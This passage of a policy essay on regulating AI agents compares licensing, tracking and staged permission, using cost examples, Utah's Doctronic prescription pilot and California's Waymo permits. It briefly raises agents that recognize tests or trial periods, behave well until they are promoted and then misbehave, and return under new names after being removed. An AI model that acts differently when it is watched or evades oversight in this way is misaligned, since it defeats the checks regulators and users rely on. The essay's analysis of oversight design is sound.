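Another invented example compares the average cost of each tool per new agent. Suppose 5% of agents are bad. A license test costs $50, catches 60% of the bad agents and wrongly bars 10% of the good ones, each of which would have produced $500 of benefits. Tracking, here meaning logs, ratings and complaint handling, costs $10 and removes a bad agent after five harmful acts that each do $20 of damage. Without tracking, a bad agent commits 100 such acts.

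Licensing then costs $50 for the test, $47.50 for the good agents it bars (0.95 × 0.10 × $500) and $40 for the bad agents that pass (0.05 × 0.40 × $2,000), or $137.50 in total. Tracking costs $10 plus $5 of harm (0.05 × $100), or $15. Licensing becomes cheaper than tracking if a bad agent's first act does $100,000 of harm and is its last under any system, because tracking removes the agent only after the harm is done.

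| | Harmful acts cost $20 each | First harmful act costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | $100 | $5,000 |
| License only | $137.50 | $2,097.50 |
| Tracking only | $15 | $5,010 |
| Both | $108.25 | $2,106.25 |

When harms are small, licensing is worse than doing nothing. Licensing and logging with reputation cost the same when a bad agent does about $2,900 of harm before somebody stops it, assuming it does the same total harm under both. If 1% of agents are bad, that threshold rises to about $14,900, because the licensing test bars good agents nearly as often as before but catches fewer bad ones.

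Whitewashing can also reverse the result. If removed agents return under new names until each has used 30, a bad agent commits 150 of the $20 acts, and tracking costs $160, more than the license. An untracked agent commits only 100 of these acts. The whitewashing agent commits more because each new name brings customers who don't yet know to avoid it. A license has a similar weakness if the authority doesn't check who is applying. A bad agent that takes the test under five names, with a 40% chance of passing each time, has a 92% chance of getting a license.

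Nobody has measured what share of AI agents are bad, what share of those a test would catch in real use, what share of good agents it would bar, or how many harmful acts an agent commits before tracking removes it. The number of lives is a guess. The example can show which inputs matter most, but not whether a particular agent needs a license.

### Four kinds of agent

Even without those figures, Shavell's considerations clearly separate some kinds of agent.

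| Agent's task | Can the provider pay for the harm? | Will anyone notice the harm? | Suitable tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking tables | Usually | Yes, by the time of the meal | Ratings and refunds |
| Paying invoices | Perhaps not, if many customers lose money | Yes, but perhaps weeks later | Registration, logs, payment limits and a stake |
| Prescribing drugs | Only with good insurance | Not always | License that widens in stages |
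| Working inside critical networks | No | Perhaps too late | License, strict limits on access, and logs |

An agent that books restaurant tables meets most of the conditions for ratings to work, since it makes many bookings and customers soon find out whether they have a table. The main gap is harm to restaurants, which don't hire the agent and may not get to rate it. An agent could book five tables for one customer and cancel four at the last minute. Restaurants can deal with that by asking for a deposit, without a regulator's help.

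The choice is less clear for agents that pay invoices. The bakery's $1,840 loss is below the $2,900 threshold in the example, but five such payments before anyone noticed would total $9,200. If the bank capped each payment to a new account at $500, five would total $2,500, which is below the threshold. An agent with many customers can do more harm before anyone stops it, but barring a good one also costs more.

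Drugs are different because patients often can't tell whether a prescription was wrong, or whether it caused an illness that appears a year later. Shavell gives health risks as an example of harm that may never lead to a lawsuit because nobody can trace it. Some of the damage is also permanent. These problems make a check beforehand worthwhile, even though many prescription renewals are routine.

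An agent that can switch off a city's power could do more damage than any provider could pay for. In Shavell's model, safety then depends almost entirely on the rule. An exam would be a weak safeguard on its own, since models may recognize tests, so limiting what the agent can do matters more. The network's operator can restrict which commands it accepts from the agent and require a person to confirm the dangerous ones. The operator also needs logs to check that the provider is obeying the rule. The Hugging Face attack showed that these limits should apply during development too.

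### Staged permission

A regulator can also use tracking and licensing in sequence. Every agent starts with limited powers, and the regulator considers its record with those powers when deciding whether to grant it more.

Limiting new agents' powers before they take the license test can be far cheaper than a license alone. In the case where the first harmful act costs $100,000, suppose new agents can at first do only $20 of harm at a time, and 70% of the bad ones misbehave anyway and lose their access. The remaining agents then take the test before getting full powers. The average cost per entrant falls from $2,097.50 to about $709. Even if the wait cost each good agent $100 of its value, the average would be about $804.

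But if every bad agent behaves well until its promotion, staging costs $2,107.50, slightly more than the license alone. Staging therefore works better against incompetence, which tends to show early, than against an agent that waits until it is promoted to steal. An agent that can recognize a test may also recognize a trial period and behave well until it ends.

The best evidence for staging comes from young drivers. Many places have graduated licensing programs, which restrict beginners' driving, for example by banning late-night trips, before they get a full license. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022), in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, concluded that these programs reduce crashes and that stricter ones seem to prevent more deaths, although the effect varies in size. The 2011 edition of their review covered 34 studies of 21 programs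 in four countries, and crash rates fell in every jurisdiction. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall was 15.5%, according to Public Health Law Research.

Some of this improvement may come from teenagers driving less. Restricting agents would reduce harm in the same way, since an agent that can't make large payments can't make large mistaken ones. But a teenager usually improves with practice, whereas an agent may repeat the same mistake until its provider studies the records and corrects it. A provider can also replace an agent's model the day after the agent is promoted, so a major update should send the agent back to an earlier stage.

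### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying staged permission for an AI agent that renews prescriptions. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose agent can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed them. Such an agent would normally be illegal under both state and federal law, but Utah granted it an exemption and the US Food and Drug Administration indicated that it would not step in, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The permission lasts 12 months under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).

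The agent can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. In the first phase, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Accounts differ on when that phase ends and what follows. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 patients afterward. IT Brief UK reports that the advance review covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

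Even if none of 250 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1 in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level. If doctors check one case in ten, about ten bad renewals will occur, on average, before they find one.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor supported 97% of the recommendations. The higher figure is less informative, because reviewing only disputed cases could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. The agent referred the other 28 requests to a doctor, and doctors judged about nine of those referrals overly cautious.

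So for every 100 requests, the agent recommended about two renewals that neither doctor supported and made about nine unnecessary referrals. These figures roughly measure the two kinds of error in the licensing example, and few other AI agents have such figures. But the sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed it. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more drugs, which would probably reduce unnecessary referrals but might also allow more doubtful renewals.

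After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found ways that someone might be able to trick the system. The office didn't yet have strong evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The office replied that a doctor still approved every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later ones, when most renewals will go out without advance approval. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argues that it is best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The leniency of Tennessee's medical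 board is a reason to doubt that doctors alone should supervise the program, but Utah would have been wise to consult its board properly before the launch. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

By October, Utah had expanded the experiment to include pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had agreed to take part, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

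### Driverless cars in California

California has a more developed version of staged permission for driverless cars. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains the latest rules. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

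The mileage requirement can't reveal rare dangers. A company that drives 50,000 miles without a serious crash could still average about one every 17,000 miles over the long run. The state therefore relies heavily on oversight after a company meets the requirement. Companies must report collisions, system failures and hard braking, and police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

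Few companies have reached the last stage. In a briefing, the California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. Only Waymo had a permit for commercial service. Cruise had lost its permits for commercial service and driverless testing.

The California DMV has both expanded and restricted where Waymo may operate. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the agency greatly enlarged the company's permitted area in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had apparently tried to get around a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV cited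 an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated incursions into construction zones.

Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, so the DMV acted on a near miss, which a lawsuit for damages usually can't do. The DMV also restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo still plans to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, which in effect returns its freeway driving to the first stage. To get the ban lifted, the company has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

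Waymo went further than the order required and paused freeway rides in every market. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides in 2026. Its cars had also entered construction zones in May, and the restrictions and corrective measures that followed evidently didn't solve the problem. A regulator should therefore retest the specific fault before restoring a permission, for example by sending the cars through dozens of staged road closures.

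### Insurance

An insurer can do some of a regulator's work, because it loses money when the provider it covers does harm. Shavell (2000) points out in *Economic Analysis of Law* that insurers often link their prices or conditions to the precautions a customer takes. Such terms give providers a reason to be careful even though the insurer pays for their mistakes.

Suppose a bookkeeping provider has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss. If it confirms every change in bank details by telephone, the chance falls to 0.2%. An insurer that just covers its expected costs would charge $1,000 a year without the calls and $200 with them. If the calls cost $300 a year, the $800 discount makes them worthwhile. But if the insurer charges everyone the same price, the provider saves $300 by skipping them. The insurer therefore needs logs to check that the provider makes the calls.

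Insurance also helps with Shavell's concern that a wrongdoer may be unable to pay. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK, and the company says this gives the AI the same legal responsibility as a prescribing doctor. If a state required such a policy for every prescribing agent, insurers would in effect decide which agents could operate.

Insurers may be less willing to cover agents that all share the same software. If 10,000 bakeries each have an independent 1% chance of a loss in a year, an insurer can expect about 100 claims. If they all use one agent and a faulty update affects every copy, the insurer could get 10,000 claims in a week. Insurers also have little history to use in setting prices. Staged pilots could provide some if regulators publish the number of harmful errors and total cases.

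### Objections to mixed systems

People who favor open entry can object that mixed systems keep the costs of both tools. In the example with $20 harms, using both costs $108.25 per entrant, while tracking alone costs $15. Overlapping permits can also add delay. A company that wants to charge passengers for driverless rides in California needs permission from both the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) and the DMV. Waymo filed a request on January 28, 2026, and the commission approved it on August 14, more than six months later. Waymo submitted a supplement in May, so the commission may not be responsible for all of that time. A small company could run out of money while it waits.

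The usual reply is that agents should have to pass an entry test only for the powers that need one. This spares agents that book restaurant tables most of the burden, but officials may find it easier to add requirements than to remove them, as they have with occupational licenses.

Supporters of strict licensing have the opposite worry, that a regulator may make the exam easier because it expects tracking to catch whatever the exam misses. In the example based on Shavell's model, the authority lowers its standard from $71 of care to $19 because providers are held responsible for 81% of their accidents. If they are actually held responsible for only 25%, the riskier providers will spend $49, and their chance of an accident will be 2% instead of 1.4%.

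Staged permission is also only as reliable as the records it is based on, and companies produce many of those records themselves. In Utah, the doctors who judged the agent worked for its provider. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the state's yearly figures on test miles and on how often safety drivers took control. A company with few takeovers may have better software, or it may have chosen easier roads or have drivers who are slow to step in.

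An agent and its reviewer may also lack the same information, which would keep the reviewer from spotting the agent's mistake. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah's AI office considered whether Doctronic's agent should have to see a patient's existing health record before renewing a drug, and compared this with the information doctors usually have. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, both the agent and the doctor who checks its work could approve a dangerous renewal, and the pilot would count this as agreement.

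Finally, a good record in ordinary conditions may not predict conduct in unusual ones. Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Six months later, they were driving into construction zones. The number of road closures a car has handled correctly would be a more useful basis for widening its permit than its total mileage. For the bakery's agent, the most useful figure would be the number of forged invoices it has caught, since paying thousands of genuine ones on time is very little evidence of how it handles a forgery.
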